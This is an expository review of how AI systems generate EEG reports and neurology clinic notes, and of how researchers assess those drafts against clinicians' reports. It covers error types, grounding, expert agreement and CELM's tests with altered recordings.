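# Evaluating AI-generated EEG reports and neurology notes against clinicians' records: grounding, factual errors and clinician review

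## What EEG reports and neurology notes contain, and how AI systems write them

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists order it mostly when they suspect epilepsy, but also for patients with confusion, coma or possible dementia. A specialist reads the recording and writes a short report, and the doctor who ordered the test usually works from that report rather than the recording. Since about 2019, researchers have built AI systems that draft such reports, and hospitals now use related systems to draft notes of clinic visits. Researchers evaluate a draft by comparing it with what a clinician wrote about the same recording or patient, and with the patient's own data. Both comparisons depend on what the document contains and where each part comes from.

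### What the recording shows

EEG electrodes pick up the summed potentials of many cortical neurons firing in synchrony (Chandrasekharan and Jacob, 2025, *Bridging neuroscience and AI*). Technicians place them at standard positions, most often those of the 10–20 system, in which letters stand for regions of the head, odd numbers for the left side and even numbers for the right. The recording tracks changes within milliseconds but is much less precise about where they arise, because the skull and scalp blur the signal and activity in deep structures hardly registers. Blinks, muscle tension, the heartbeat and electrical equipment also leave traces in the recording, called artifacts.

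EEG readers describe the signal largely by its frequency: delta (below 4 Hz), theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and beta (13 to 30 Hz). An awake adult with closed eyes normally shows an alpha rhythm over the back of the head, called the posterior dominant rhythm. It is the main feature of the background activity, the ongoing rhythms of the recording. Slow waves across the whole head can accompany metabolic or degenerative disease, while slow waves over one region can point to a local lesion. Among passing events, readers are most interested in epileptiform discharges, which are brief sharp waveforms associated with a tendency to seizures.

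### The parts of a report

*Guideline 7* of the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society (Tatum, Selioutski and colleagues, 2016) sets out the format that several of the AI systems follow. It divides the report of a routine adult EEG into history, technical description, EEG description, impression and clinical correlation. The EEG description begins with the posterior dominant rhythm, in hertz and microvolts, when the patient is most alert. It then covers the other rhythms, sleep, and the response to overbreathing and flashing lights, two routine ways of provoking abnormalities. For discharges, the writer gives their location, shape and pattern, and how often they occur. For seizures, the writer gives the onset, spread and duration. The description should be objective enough for another reader to reanalyze later.

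The impression is for the referring doctor. It begins by classifying the EEG as normal or abnormal, then lists the main findings in order of importance, preferably no more than three or four. Tatum and colleagues observe that the impression is often the only part of major interest to the clinician, so an error there can matter more than the same error in the description. The clinical correlation relates the findings to the reason for the test. Writers may also suggest further tests there, but the guideline discourages treatment advice and the stock phrase "clinical correlation is advised".

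A European working group put more of the report into fixed fields. In *Standardized Computer-based Organized Reporting of EEG* (SCORE), Beniczky, Aurlien and colleagues (2013) presented software with 13 elements, from personal data to diagnostic significance. The technician can fill in the first four. The physician then picks predefined terms for the features present in the recording, including a side and region for each location, one of five ranges for the amplitude of the posterior rhythm, and a name, place, timing and response to stimulation for each discharge. The software assembles the report and stores the choices in a database. Beniczky and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement between readers to free text, which lets them skip features and use local vocabulary. Fixed fields also let a program compare two SCORE records directly, without someone first having to extract the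 findings from free text. The American Epilepsy Society's *EEG Reporting Toolkit* provides downloadable templates that are less rigid than SCORE.

The following report is invented. It is about a 34-year-old woman and covers sleep, discharges and seizures separately, whereas Guideline 7 puts them together under the EEG description.

| Part | Text of the report | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
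| History | Two spells of lost awareness in three months. Takes levetiracetam 500 mg twice daily. No earlier EEG. | Referral and patient record |
| Technical quality | 30 minutes, 21 electrodes, 10–20 system. Awake at start. Muscle artifact in the first two minutes. | Technician's log; signal for the artifact |
| Background activity | Posterior rhythm 9.5 Hz, 40 µV, symmetric, reacts to eye opening. Intermittent 2–3 Hz slowing, left temporal. | Signal |
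| Activation | Overbreathing with good effort and flashing lights: no change. | Signal for the response; log for the procedure |
| Sleep | Drowsiness and light sleep, with symmetric sleep spindles. | Signal |
| Epileptiform discharges | Five single sharp waves, left anterior temporal, all in drowsiness or sleep. | Signal |
| Seizures | None recorded. | Signal, plus video or a witness for behavior |
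| Impression | Abnormal: (1) left anterior temporal sharp waves; (2) intermittent left temporal slowing. | Signal, read in light of age and alertness |
| Clinical correlation | The sharp waves make focal seizures a more likely cause of the spells. The slowing suggests a local disturbance of uncertain cause. | Signal and history together |

Signal and history are hard to separate cleanly in an EEG report. Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun (2026), in *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild*, sorted the sections of hospital reports into "Clinical Context", which nobody can infer from the recording, and "EEG Findings", which they treat as directly inferable and which include interpretations. But whether a 9.5 Hz rhythm is normal depends on the patient's age and state of alertness. The traces may show how the brain responded to overbreathing, but the instruction to overbreathe and the patient's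 effort are recorded in the technician's log. Sameh, Kuruppu and colleagues (2026), in *ERIA*, left activation procedures out of their scoring for this reason. Interpretation can depend even more on the history. One of the sample phrases in Guideline 7 links a pattern of bursts and suppression to a poor prognosis after cardiac arrest, provided that no anesthetic drugs are involved. The pattern is in the signal, but the information about the arrest and the drugs is in the patient's record, so a system that receives only the waveform could not report it without guessing.

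A neurology clinic note draws far more on the patient's record and the consultation than on signals such as EEG. It typically contains the patient's account of the illness, current medication, physical examination findings, the neurologist's assessment and a plan. Much of this information is only spoken until someone writes it down.

### How systems produce a draft

CELM, a model built by Pradeepkumar and colleagues, generates reports directly from EEG recordings. A two-hour recording of 22 channels at 200 samples a second holds about 31.7 million values, far more than a language model can take as input. CELM therefore cuts the recording into ten-second stretches, and a pretrained network condenses each one into a single vector, which leaves 720 vectors. A smaller network relates these vectors to one another in time order and converts them into the format the language model uses for words.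 The language model then generates the report from the converted vectors, a prompt and, where available, the patient's history. The team trained only this smaller network, using data from a collection of 9,922 hospital reports. No step produces a list of measurements that a clinician could inspect. CELM often describes the slow activity in mildly abnormal recordings correctly but then labels the recordings normal, so the description and impression in a draft can contradict each other. Its developers present it as a drafting aid that needs a neurologist's review.

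End-to-end models are not always trained on clinicians' reports. *NeuroNarrator* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe ten-second EEG segments, using about 160,000 segments from 16 public datasets. GPT-4.1 wrote the target texts from measured frequencies, the distribution of signal power over the scalp and the labels in each dataset. Those labels could include the person's diagnosis, which ten seconds of signal may not reveal. Because the target texts are another model's paraphrase, agreement with them gives a hospital little evidence that the trained model would agree with a neurologist.

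Another approach gives a language model a set of signal-analysis programs and lets it choose which to run. *EEGAgent* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that screens a recording in ten-second windows, examines suspicious ones second by second, and fills in a template based on Guideline 7. The paper's example report, for a 55-year-old woman, places "focal epileptiform discharges" over the left fronto-central region at 500 seconds, with a "seizure probability" of 72%. A clinician can check the recording at that second, which is an advantage over CELM. The same report states that no electrographic seizures were detected, so the clinician needs to know what the detector behind the 72% was trained to find. Zhao and colleagues had no clinician reports paired with their recordings and presented the example as a test of feasibility.

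ERIA works similarly but uses a much smaller language model, which never receives the waveform itself. The model receives the outputs of separate tools for signal quality, frequency content, symmetry, abnormal background, sleep stage, seizure-like activity and discharges, and can request more before writing. The final version made about 47 tool calls per recording. ERIA can properly report only what these tools measure. Sameh and colleagues used an automatic procedure to improve the model's written instructions, with clinicians' reports as feedback. The improved instructions told the model to inspect sleep spindles and two other sleep waveforms, but ERIA has no dedicated detector for any of the three. An ERIA draft could therefore include a sentence about symmetric spindles, like the one in the invented report, without a measurement to support it.

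Drafting from measured values is simpler, since the language model only has to turn finished results into prose. In *A Hybrid Artificial Intelligence System for Automated EEG Background Analysis*, Tung, Liang and colleagues (2024) printed one set of results next to the report that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, wrote from it. The results list either a focal slow wave or an asymmetry, with lower alpha amplitude at electrodes F8 and F4. The report's conclusion keeps the either/or, but its clinical correlation drops it and discusses focal slowing as a possible sign of structural brain abnormality. The report then recommends a brain scan. It also omits the four bad channels listed in the results, which include F8. Both texts give the background amplitude as 10 to 50 millivolts. Scalp EEG is measured in microvolts, so the language model copied a thousandfold error. Tung and colleagues report 100%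 accuracy for the generated reports, as verified by three LLM judges (large language models that check another model's text). The judges classified each report only on generalized slowing and focal abnormality, and the printed example would pass on both.

A system can also write from earlier reports. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Interictal Epileptiform Discharge Detection Method Based on Scalp EEG*, match a five-second segment to the most similar segments in an archive and give the texts attached to those segments to a language model. The clinician can inspect these texts, but they describe other stretches of EEG. If a close match has left-sided sharp waves, the report could place a patient's right-sided discharges on the left. The study's private dataset is a lenient test of this risk because it comes from 11 children, and the training and test segments come from the same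 children. Successive windows also start only a twentieth of a second apart, so the closest match may be nearly the same piece of signal.

AI systems usually write clinic notes from text or speech. Summarizers condense notes already in the record, while ambient scribes record the consultation and draft a note from it. The sources cited here on scribes come from general medicine, not neurology. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a tool at Singapore General Hospital called Note Buddy, which transcribes the conversation, identifies the speakers, and uses GPT-4o to reorganize the transcript into a consultation note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that such a draft is not a direct record of the visit, because the system converts sound to data and data to text, and a model then reshapes the text. Information can be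 lost or changed at each step. If a neurologist tests a reflex without saying anything aloud, the recording won't include the result. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists missing and incorrect content among the safety questions that still need research.

### Terms for comparing a draft with the record

Suppose a system drafts this for the invented patient: "Posterior rhythm 9.5 Hz, symmetric. Five right anterior temporal sharp waves in drowsiness and sleep. No seizures. Abnormal EEG, in keeping with the known hippocampal scarring." This draft is the generated report, and the clinician's version in the table is the reference report. A claim is a single checkable statement from either report, such as "Posterior rhythm 9.5 Hz".

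The word "right" is a contradiction, a statement incompatible with the source or the reference. The missing left temporal slowing is an omission, clinically relevant information that the draft leaves out. The hippocampal scarring is a hallucination, a statement that nothing in the source data supports, assuming the patient's record contains no such finding. Someone comparing only the two reports would have to mark the scarring "not addressed", meaning neither supported nor contradicted, because the reference report does not mention the hippocampus. The categories can overlap, since the contradiction is also a hallucination if the signal shows no sharp waves on the right.

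A finding is grounded if it rests on the patient's own data. Grounding has two components, dependence and traceability. Dependence means that the findings change when the data change. If a system that wrote 9.5 Hz for one patient is given another patient's recording with a 7 Hz rhythm, it should no longer write 9.5 Hz. A model that wrote 9.5 Hz for every adult would be correct about a patient whose rhythm is 9.5 Hz, but the finding would still be ungrounded. Traceability means that a reader can trace the figure back to a particular stretch of signal or a measurement.

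Evaluators can then check whether the draft agrees with the clinician's report, whether it is true of the patient, and whether it is safe to use. Checking agreement requires only the two reports, but checking truth requires the recording and the rest of the record because, as Sameh and colleagues acknowledge, reference reports may omit findings. A draft that mentions a sharp wave the clinician overlooked agrees less with the clinician's report but describes the patient more accurately. Safety also depends on an error's severity, meaning the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and on whether the clinician who signs the report notices it. In the invented case, writing 9.4 Hz instead of 9.5 Hz for the rhythm would change nothing in the woman's care, but writing "right" instead of "left" could lead clinicians to look for a lesion on the wrong side of her brain.

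## The clinician-written report as a standard of truth

A reference report describes what one clinician saw in a recording and thought worth mentioning. An evaluator who compares an AI-generated draft with it can see where the two conflict, but not which is wrong. The comparison also assumes that the report belongs to the recording, and researchers often have to reconstruct that link from hospital archives.

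### From hospital archives to reference texts

Pradeepkumar and colleagues built CELM's reference texts from version 4.1 of the Harvard Electroencephalography Database and a linked repository of neurology reports. They used material from two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's. The repository links each report to one or more recordings by comparing the report's time with the start time in the recording's file. If a patient had two recordings within a few days, a report could be linked to the wrong one, and a system that described the recording correctly would lose marks.

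The team then divided the free text into sections. They compiled a list of headings and searched each report for exact matches. If a clinician used an unlisted heading, or none, the search could miss the section, and the clinician would appear not to have reported its findings. For each heading found, the team had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model running on their own computers, copy out the text that belonged to it. They handled one section at a time to keep the model from inventing text or mixing sections. The model could still cut a passage short or drop a word, and dropping "no" from "no epileptiform discharges" would reverse its meaning. Finally, the team mapped the hospitals' various headings onto standard ones, such as "background activity" and "impressions/interpretations". If a heading was mapped wrongly, even correctly copied text would be compared with the wrong part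 of the draft.

Pradeepkumar and colleagues checked the extraction by hand in 50 reports. They scored 150 extracted sections from 0 (failed or empty) to 3 (faithful), and the mean was 2.9. All 80 headings they examined were correctly mapped. That mean implies a loss of about 15 points out of 450, which could be 15 slightly misplaced boundaries or five complete failures. Because they compared the extracted text with the original reports, the results are good evidence that the copying worked. They did not test whether the reports belonged to the recordings, and the number of sections the search missed cannot be estimated from a sample of extracted sections.

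The pipeline produced 12,290 reports from 10,886 patients, each matched to one or more recordings. For training and testing, the team kept only reports matched to a single recording, since it may be unclear which of several recordings contained a given finding. It also excluded portable EEGs at both hospitals and, at Massachusetts General, recordings longer than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), because they would have caused memory problems. That left 9,922 reports on 9,048 patients, with about 11,000 hours of EEG. Staff often record portable EEGs at the bedsides of patients who are too ill to move, so the benchmark probably contains too few of the sickest patients to show how CELM would perform in intensive care.

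The two hospitals also have different reporting styles. Most Brigham reports contain only a description of the EEG, while Massachusetts General reports have more sections. When CELM was trained on Brigham reports and tested on Massachusetts General ones, its word overlap with the references was 0.36, compared with 0.56 for a model trained on Massachusetts General reports. The gap in a measure of similarity in meaning was much smaller, at 0.80 compared with 0.87. Pradeepkumar and colleagues attribute the gap to reporting style. Patients and types of visit also differ between the hospitals, so some of the gap may reflect clinical mistakes. Either way, a score against a reference report partly measures how well a system has learned one hospital's reporting style.

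### References that no clinician wrote

Some developers avoid the pairing problem by generating the reference text. For NeuroCorpus-160K, the collection behind NeuroNarrator, Wang and colleagues put each segment's measurements and labels into a template, then had GPT-4.1 turn it into prose. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the electrodes into three groups by power, which let them describe where the signal was strongest. GPT-4.1 also received context from the preceding segments. The collection has 160,249 training segments and 13,714 test segments, and the two sets come from different people.

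An evaluator can check such a text against its template, which is seldom possible with a hospital report. But the template describes power, not the shape of individual waves, so the text can properly mention a sharp wave only if someone labeled it in the original dataset. The clustering is also relative, so it picks out a highest-power group of electrodes even in an entirely normal segment, and GPT-4.1 may then describe that region as if it were a finding. Several of the 16 datasets, including collections on emotion recognition and imagined movement, have little to do with clinical reporting. GPT-4.1 wrote the texts for both training and testing NeuroNarrator.

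Zhao and colleagues had no paired reports for EEGAgent and used labels on individual events instead. They counted a detection as correct if it was on the same channel as a labeled epileptiform event and the two overlapped by more than 70%. EEGAgent's hit rate was 69.3% and its false rate was 44.8%. Event labels give a time and a channel, which free-text reports often lack, so they test more strictly whether a system finds discharges in the right place. They don't test whether the system chose the important findings for the report or drew the right conclusion from them.

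*Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (Gan, Barlow and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic epilepsy letters designed to be shared for training models to extract how often a patient has seizures. The team adapted ten base letters from real ones at King's College Hospital in London and removed anything that could identify a patient. GPT-5 then rewrote the base letters around new descriptions of seizure frequency, each with a known label. GPT-5 also read the finished letters, and the team kept the 15,099 from which it recovered the right label. This filter removes letters that are hard for GPT-5 to interpret, but real letters are often unclear. In the study's test set of 300 real letters, 163 gave no usable seizure frequency.

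Two neurologists each judged the same 60 letters without knowing which were real. Both classified every real letter as written by a doctor. One also mistook one of the 30 synthetic letters for a doctor's work (3.3%), and the other mistook seven (23.3%). The neurologists found the synthetic letters clinically coherent but too thorough, in a style that reminded them of American insurance paperwork. Some included broad blood tests or detailed heart and lung examinations, which are unusual at a British epilepsy follow-up. Other signs were the frequent use of "per", implausibly short intervals between appointments, and an overly structured narrative.

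The thoroughness matters most for evaluation because doctors leave out what they consider irrelevant, so a suitably brief draft would appear full of omissions next to a synthetic reference that includes everything. Synthetic letters can still be good training material. Models that Gan and colleagues trained only on synthetic letters assigned up to about 86% of the real test letters to the correct one of four broad categories. Two senior epilepsy clinicians had double-checked the labels on the test letters, so the result reflects performance on real documents, which the test texts in NeuroCorpus-160K cannot show.

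### How far experts agree

Even when a clinician wrote the reference, another expert might have read the same recording differently. Researchers usually measure agreement between readers with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

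The largest study of epileptiform discharges discussed here is *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (Jing, Herlopian and colleagues, 2020). ("Interictal" means between seizures.) It used recordings from Massachusetts General, which also supplied half of CELM's reports. The researchers collected candidate discharges from 991 recordings whose reports mentioned at least one, and added 660 random waveforms from 60 recordings reported as free of discharges, for a total of 13,262 waveforms. Eight experts independently voted on each waveform. Pairs of experts agreed on 72.4% of the waveforms, for a kappa of 0.49, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 46%. They agreed 80.9% of the time on whether a recording contained any discharges, with a kappa of 0.69. This recording-level agreement may not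 carry over to readers who have to search a whole recording, because the experts judged preselected waveforms, each shown in ten seconds of EEG.

Much of the disagreement came from how cautious each expert was. Jing and colleagues fitted one statistical model that estimated from a waveform's shape how likely it was to be a discharge, then gave each expert a personal cutoff on that scale. With these cutoffs, the model reproduced a median of 80% of an expert's votes. Two of the eight experts tended to accept more waveforms as discharges than the group did, and two tended to accept fewer. If a strict reader wrote the reference report, a draft that matches a lenient reader's judgment will seem to contain invented discharges.

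Applying written criteria did not improve agreement among experts. In *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts*, Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025) had nine experts judge 200 candidate discharges twice, at least 30 days apart. The second time, the experts also marked which of six criteria from the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology each waveform met. Agreement was 0.48 without the criteria and 0.47 with them, measured by a version of kappa called AC1. All nine experts already knew the criteria, which may be why using them explicitly changed so little.

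In the first round, AC1 was 0.62 for the 100 waveforms from patients with a diagnosis established by video monitoring, but only 0.34 for 100 waveforms chosen to range from clear to disputed. A kappa therefore depends heavily on how many borderline cases the researchers include. In *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery*, two neurophysiologists classified 64 recordings from 16 patients who had had the same type of operation, and reached a kappa of about 0.89 for both background activity and the presence of discharges. *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity* reports a kappa of only 0.10 among four epileptologists (neurologists who specialize in epilepsy) reading recordings from critically ill patients. Kappa rose to 0.26 after software reduced the artifacts and to 0.51 when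 drugs had paralyzed the patients' muscles.

The study of critically ill patients is the most direct test of a reference report among these studies because it also compared the epileptologists' readings with the clinical report. The epileptologists agreed with the report on whether discharges were present 60.0% of the time at first (chance would give 50%) and 73.3% of the time after paralysis. They read segments, while the clinician who wrote the report may have seen more of the recording. Still, an AI draft that conflicted with 40% of such reports would do no worse on this measure than the specialists did at first.

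Agreement can be much higher on whole routine recordings, at least for seizures. In *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021), both professions independently read 1,528 twenty-minute recordings and agreed 97% of the time on seizures and status epilepticus (a prolonged seizure or a run of them). Percentages like this can make readers look more reliable than they are when a finding is rare, because most of the agreement may come from recordings where neither reader reported it.

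Experts also sometimes change their answers when they read the same EEG again. In *Intra-rater reliability in EEG interpretation by experts*, 13 experts with an average of 19 years' experience gave the same answer on a second reading 90% of the time for epileptiform abnormalities and 82% of the time for non-epileptiform abnormalities, such as slowing. If a system matched its references on 95% of non-epileptiform abnormalities, it would agree with the clinicians more often than these experts agreed with themselves. An evaluator would then want to check whether the recordings were unusually easy or the system had seen the reference texts in training.

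One remedy is to use more readers. *Moving the field forward*, a review of automated discharge detection, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires three EEG readers to annotate the data when a developer seeks approval for an algorithm, while some research papers rely on one. Hospital reports are more like those papers, because a single reader typically interprets each EEG, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

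### What clinicians leave out and what they add

When experts disagree about an EEG, often one of them has recorded nothing. In *Interrater reliability of interictal EEG waveforms in Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome*, three pediatric epileptologists classified 1,350 events in EEGs from healthy children and children with this severe form of epilepsy. Their labels conflicted most often because one of them had marked an event as nothing. The researchers could see these disagreements because every rater had to respond to every event. But a clinician writing a report leaves out a waveform that seems unremarkable, so a later evaluator cannot tell whether the clinician rejected it or never noticed it.

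Clinicians also draw on information that may not be in any file. An EEG reader may have spoken with the technician or remember the patient's previous recording. Gan and colleagues describe a similar problem in clinic letters, where a neurologist may give the number of seizures "since I last saw the patient" without stating when that was. The neurologist can convert that number into a monthly rate, but a system with only the letter cannot. If the reference contains a conclusion based on such knowledge and the draft omits it, the omission shows that the system lacked information, not that it misread the data.

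Clinicians' own notes can be wrong too. The clearest figures come from neurosurgery, not neurology. Reviewers compared 49 handwritten neurosurgical notes with recordings and transcripts of what took place, and counted 131 omissions, 23 hallucinations and 15 distortions (facts the clinician had written down incorrectly). The hallucinations included complete examinations that nobody had dictated and discussions of surgical risk that were not on the recording. In one distortion, the clinician wrote "right" for a structure that, according to the recording, the surgeon had moved to the left. The reviewers judged the overall clinical impact of the errors to be major in 19 notes.

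Some of these hallucinations may be true, such as "normal gait" written by a surgeon who silently watched the patient walk in. The omissions are firmer evidence, because the missing content is on the recording. If evaluators used such notes as references, they would penalize a draft for leaving out an examination that never happened. Developers who trained a system on them could also teach it to write "normal gait" by default.

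### A sharp wave that the reference does not mention

All of these problems arise when a draft contains a finding that is missing from the clinician's report. One of CELM's published drafts describes "moderate left temporal slowing at 2-3 hz", but the passage of the clinician's report printed beside it doesn't mention temporal slowing. Readers can't tell from the two texts alone whether the slowing is present in the EEG recording.

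Suppose a system drafts a report for the 34-year-old woman in the invented example. It correctly lists her five left anterior temporal sharp waves, then adds one right temporal sharp wave during drowsiness. The clinician's report does not mention the right side, so the added claim is "not addressed". It would contradict the reference if the clinician had written "no discharges on the right". The omission is still some evidence against the claim, since a clinician who counted and located five discharges was evidently looking for them. It would be weaker evidence if the clinician had written only "occasional sharp waves".

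An evaluator should first open the original report and confirm that it belongs to this recording and that the pipeline did not drop a sentence about the right side. The next step is to find the waveform, which takes a minute if the draft gives a time. Otherwise, someone has to search the right temporal channels through all 30 minutes, or at least through every stretch of drowsiness.

One more expert opinion is not enough to judge a candidate waveform, because pairs of experts often disagree. Yuan and colleagues cite research that found about seven readers to be the best compromise between accuracy and practicality. The readers should not see the draft or the reference, and the evaluator should mix the waveform with others, including some from normal recordings, as Jing and colleagues did. Otherwise the readers will know that somebody has already called it a sharp wave.

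*Measuring expertise in identifying interictal epileptiform discharges* reports that experts accepted a median of 80% of the discharges in the test (their sensitivity) and 17.7% of the waveforms that were not discharges (their false positive rate). As a rough estimate, if eight such readers voted, a real discharge would receive between six and seven votes on average and a harmless waveform between one and two, so four votes would leave the question open. This estimate treats every waveform as equally difficult, and an unusually ambiguous discharge could receive fewer votes. At this sensitivity, a competent reader misses about one discharge in five, so it would be unremarkable if the original clinician had missed this one.

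| What the checks find | Most likely explanation | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The report belongs to another recording, or the original text mentions the right side | The benchmark is faulty | The draft needs a fresh comparison with the correct text |
| There is no sharp waveform in the right temporal channels | The system invented the finding | Without a time in the draft, the search may have missed it |
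| There is an artifact, or a waveform that nearly all readers reject | The system misread real signal | A few readers may still accept it |
| Nearly all readers accept the waveform as a discharge | The clinician missed it or left it out | Readers with similar training can share a mistake |
| The readers are divided | It is a matter of judgment | Later evidence from the patient may favor one side |

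Only the clinician who wrote the report could say whether the omission was deliberate. That clinician may have seen the waveform and dismissed it as a wicket spike, a harmless pattern that readers sometimes mistake for a discharge, and may not remember doing so months later.

When experts disagree about a waveform, evidence from outside the recording can help. Yuan and colleagues discuss a matching discharge picked up by electrodes inside the skull and a recorded seizure from the same region. Most patients who have a routine EEG never have either kind of recording. A later right temporal seizure would make the draft's claim more plausible, but it would not prove that this waveform was a discharge. In their study, a majority of the nine experts initially rejected 11 of the 54 waveforms from patients with confirmed epileptic seizures. The experts may have missed 11 discharges, or some of the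 waveforms may have been harmless even though the patients had epilepsy.

A research team could have a panel check a random sample of the extra findings and estimate what share are inventions, since thousands of test reports would contain too many to review in full. Evaluators can count the rest as "not addressed", separately from confirmed errors. Counting every extra finding as a hallucination would give developers a reason to build systems that copy the reference reader's habits, including missed discharges.

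## Whether a generated report rests on the patient's recording

A generated report can share much of its wording with the clinician's report without being based on the patient's EEG, because clinicians at one hospital often describe different recordings in the same stock sentences. In one example that Pradeepkumar and colleagues give from Brigham and Women's, CELM's draft and the clinician's report both begin by describing a well-organized waking background. The clinician then describes frequent epileptiform discharges from several regions, which dominate the recording, while CELM's draft instead describes a symmetric alpha rhythm of 11 Hz. The shared opening counts as agreement when the wording is compared, although CELM could have written it about almost any patient.

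### Dependence without traceability, and the reverse

The two components of grounding, dependence and traceability, need different tests. Evaluators test dependence by rerunning the system with a changed recording and checking whether the findings change. They test traceability by looking for the signal or measurement behind each statement in a single draft.

Suppose an end-to-end model writes "intermittent left temporal slowing" for the 34-year-old woman in the invented example, and drops the phrase when an evaluator substitutes a recording without slowing. The finding then depends on the recording, but if the model gives no time or channel, her neurologist still has to search 30 minutes of EEG to confirm it.

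A system's report can also be traceable to the recording without depending on it. One program could write the same normal report for every patient, and a second could search each recording for a ten-second stretch to fit each sentence. For a healthy patient, every sentence would link to a real stretch of signal that supports it, even though the text did not depend on the recording. The second program would even find apparent support for "no epileptiform discharges" in the woman's recording, since about 175 of its 180 ten-second stretches contain none. A negative finding is traceable only if the reader can confirm that the system examined the whole recording.

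### CELM without the recording, and with nothing else

Pradeepkumar and colleagues compared CELM with eleven general and medical language models that received no EEG. These models got only the names of the sections to write and patient details such as age, sex, medication and the reason for the test. The developers treat these scores as a lower bound, meaning what a model can achieve without the signal. On the Brigham test reports, the best of the eleven scored 0.278 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, while CELM scored 0.641. Qwen3-4B, the language model inside CELM, scored 0.269 on its own.

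Two other groups of baselines did receive the EEG in some form. Language models given a list of signal power in five frequency bands scored at most 0.289. The strongest baseline overall scored 0.308. It used the same pretrained EEG network as CELM but connected it to a language model through a single linear layer.

The gap between 0.269 and 0.641 includes the effect of training as well as any contribution from the recording. CELM was trained on about 2,900 Brigham reports, while the text-only models were given none. Training left CELM's language model unchanged but adjusted the network that feeds it vectors, and those vectors can steer it toward the hospital's phrasing, much as a written instruction would.

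The linear-layer baseline partly addresses this objection. Its developers trained it on the same reports and it scored only 0.308, so seeing the reports did not automatically teach a model the style. But the layer may have been too simple to learn either the style or the signal, because it has about a third as many trainable values as CELM's network and converts each ten-second stretch separately.

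In another test, CELM wrote reports from the EEG alone, without any patient history. It scored 0.51 on reports from Massachusetts General and 0.56 on those from Brigham, about twice the scores of the best baselines. Pradeepkumar and colleagues conclude that CELM extracts clinically relevant information from the signal. The result shows that CELM is not simply elaborating on the history, but it could still be reproducing a memorized typical report, because removing the history does not remove the phrases it has learned. The Brigham score comes from recordings whose reports had no history section. Those patients are not the ones behind the 0.641, so the difference between the two scores does not measure what the history adds.

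### Five altered recordings

The developers recognized that CELM might have learned a hospital's templates, and they tested this by altering the EEG while leaving the trained model as it was. They used the Brigham test set and made five kinds of change:

- They gave CELM a recording from a randomly chosen other patient.
- They shuffled the channels, so that a signal from the left temple might appear under the label of an electrode at the back of the head.
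- They shuffled the order of the ten-second stretches, called epochs.
- They replaced the signal with random noise of the same overall size.
- They repeated one randomly chosen epoch for the length of the recording.

The first two columns of numbers below are the published results, and the last two are calculations explained further on. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts.

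| EEG that CELM received | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Share of failed outputs that would explain the BERTScore | ROUGE-1 of the other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own | 0.641 | 0.876 | (baseline) | 0.64 |
| Another patient's | 0.390 | 0.544 | 38% | 0.63 |
| Channels shuffled | 0.437 | 0.593 | 32% | 0.65 |
| Epochs shuffled | 0.394 | 0.531 | 39% | 0.65 |
| Noise | 0.390 | 0.526 | 40% | 0.65 |
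| One epoch repeated | 0.423 | 0.581 | 34% | 0.64 |

All five drops are statistically significant. Pradeepkumar and colleagues interpret them as evidence that CELM relies on the recording and not on templates alone. They think the result for shuffled epochs suggests that CELM is sensitive to the order of events, and the result for shuffled channels suggests that it uses electrode positions.

However, CELM scored 0.390 with another patient's EEG, while the best baseline scored 0.308 with the correct patient's EEG. CELM therefore keeps much of its advantage over the baselines even without the patient's own recording.

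The BERTScores raise a more serious doubt about whether CELM consistently wrote readable reports when given another patient's recording. Fluent EEG reports are similar enough to score well on this measure even when they describe different findings. Qwen3-4B, writing without any EEG, averaged 0.787 with a standard deviation of only 0.018. If CELM had written fluent reports with the wrong findings, its average should also have been near 0.79. It was 0.544, with a standard deviation of 0.437. The largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.498, so the scores must have clustered near the two ends of the scale. Many outputs apparently scored close to zero, which is very unlikely for a readable English report.

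The likeliest explanation is that some outputs failed outright. CELM has to return its report in a strict computer format, and an empty or malformed answer could score zero. Some of the baselines have average BERTScores as low as 0.02, so the scoring procedure evidently does give such values. Suppose that a share *f* of the outputs scored zero and the rest kept their usual mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Then:

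mean = (1 − f) × m

variance = (1 − f) × (s² + m²) − mean²

With *f* = 0.38 and the values for the patients' own recordings (*m* = 0.876, *s* = 0.152), the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44, almost exactly what the developers reported. The same failure rate predicts a mean ROUGE-1 of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with published values of 0.390 and 0.322.

The table applies the same calculation to the other alterations. The drop in BERTScore gives the share of outputs that failed, and dividing the published ROUGE-1 by the share that remained gives the average ROUGE-1 of the remaining outputs. That average is between 0.63 and 0.65 in every condition, compared with 0.64 for the patients' own recordings. If this account is right, the usable reports CELM produced from pure noise matched the clinician's wording about as well, on average, as its reports from the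 real EEG did.

ROUGE-1 and BERTScore fall by different amounts when the text itself changes. When CELM wrote reports for a hospital it had not trained on, ROUGE-1 fell by 36% and BERTScore by 8%. In the five altered conditions, the two measures fell by nearly the same percentage, as they would if some reports had disappeared and the others had barely changed.

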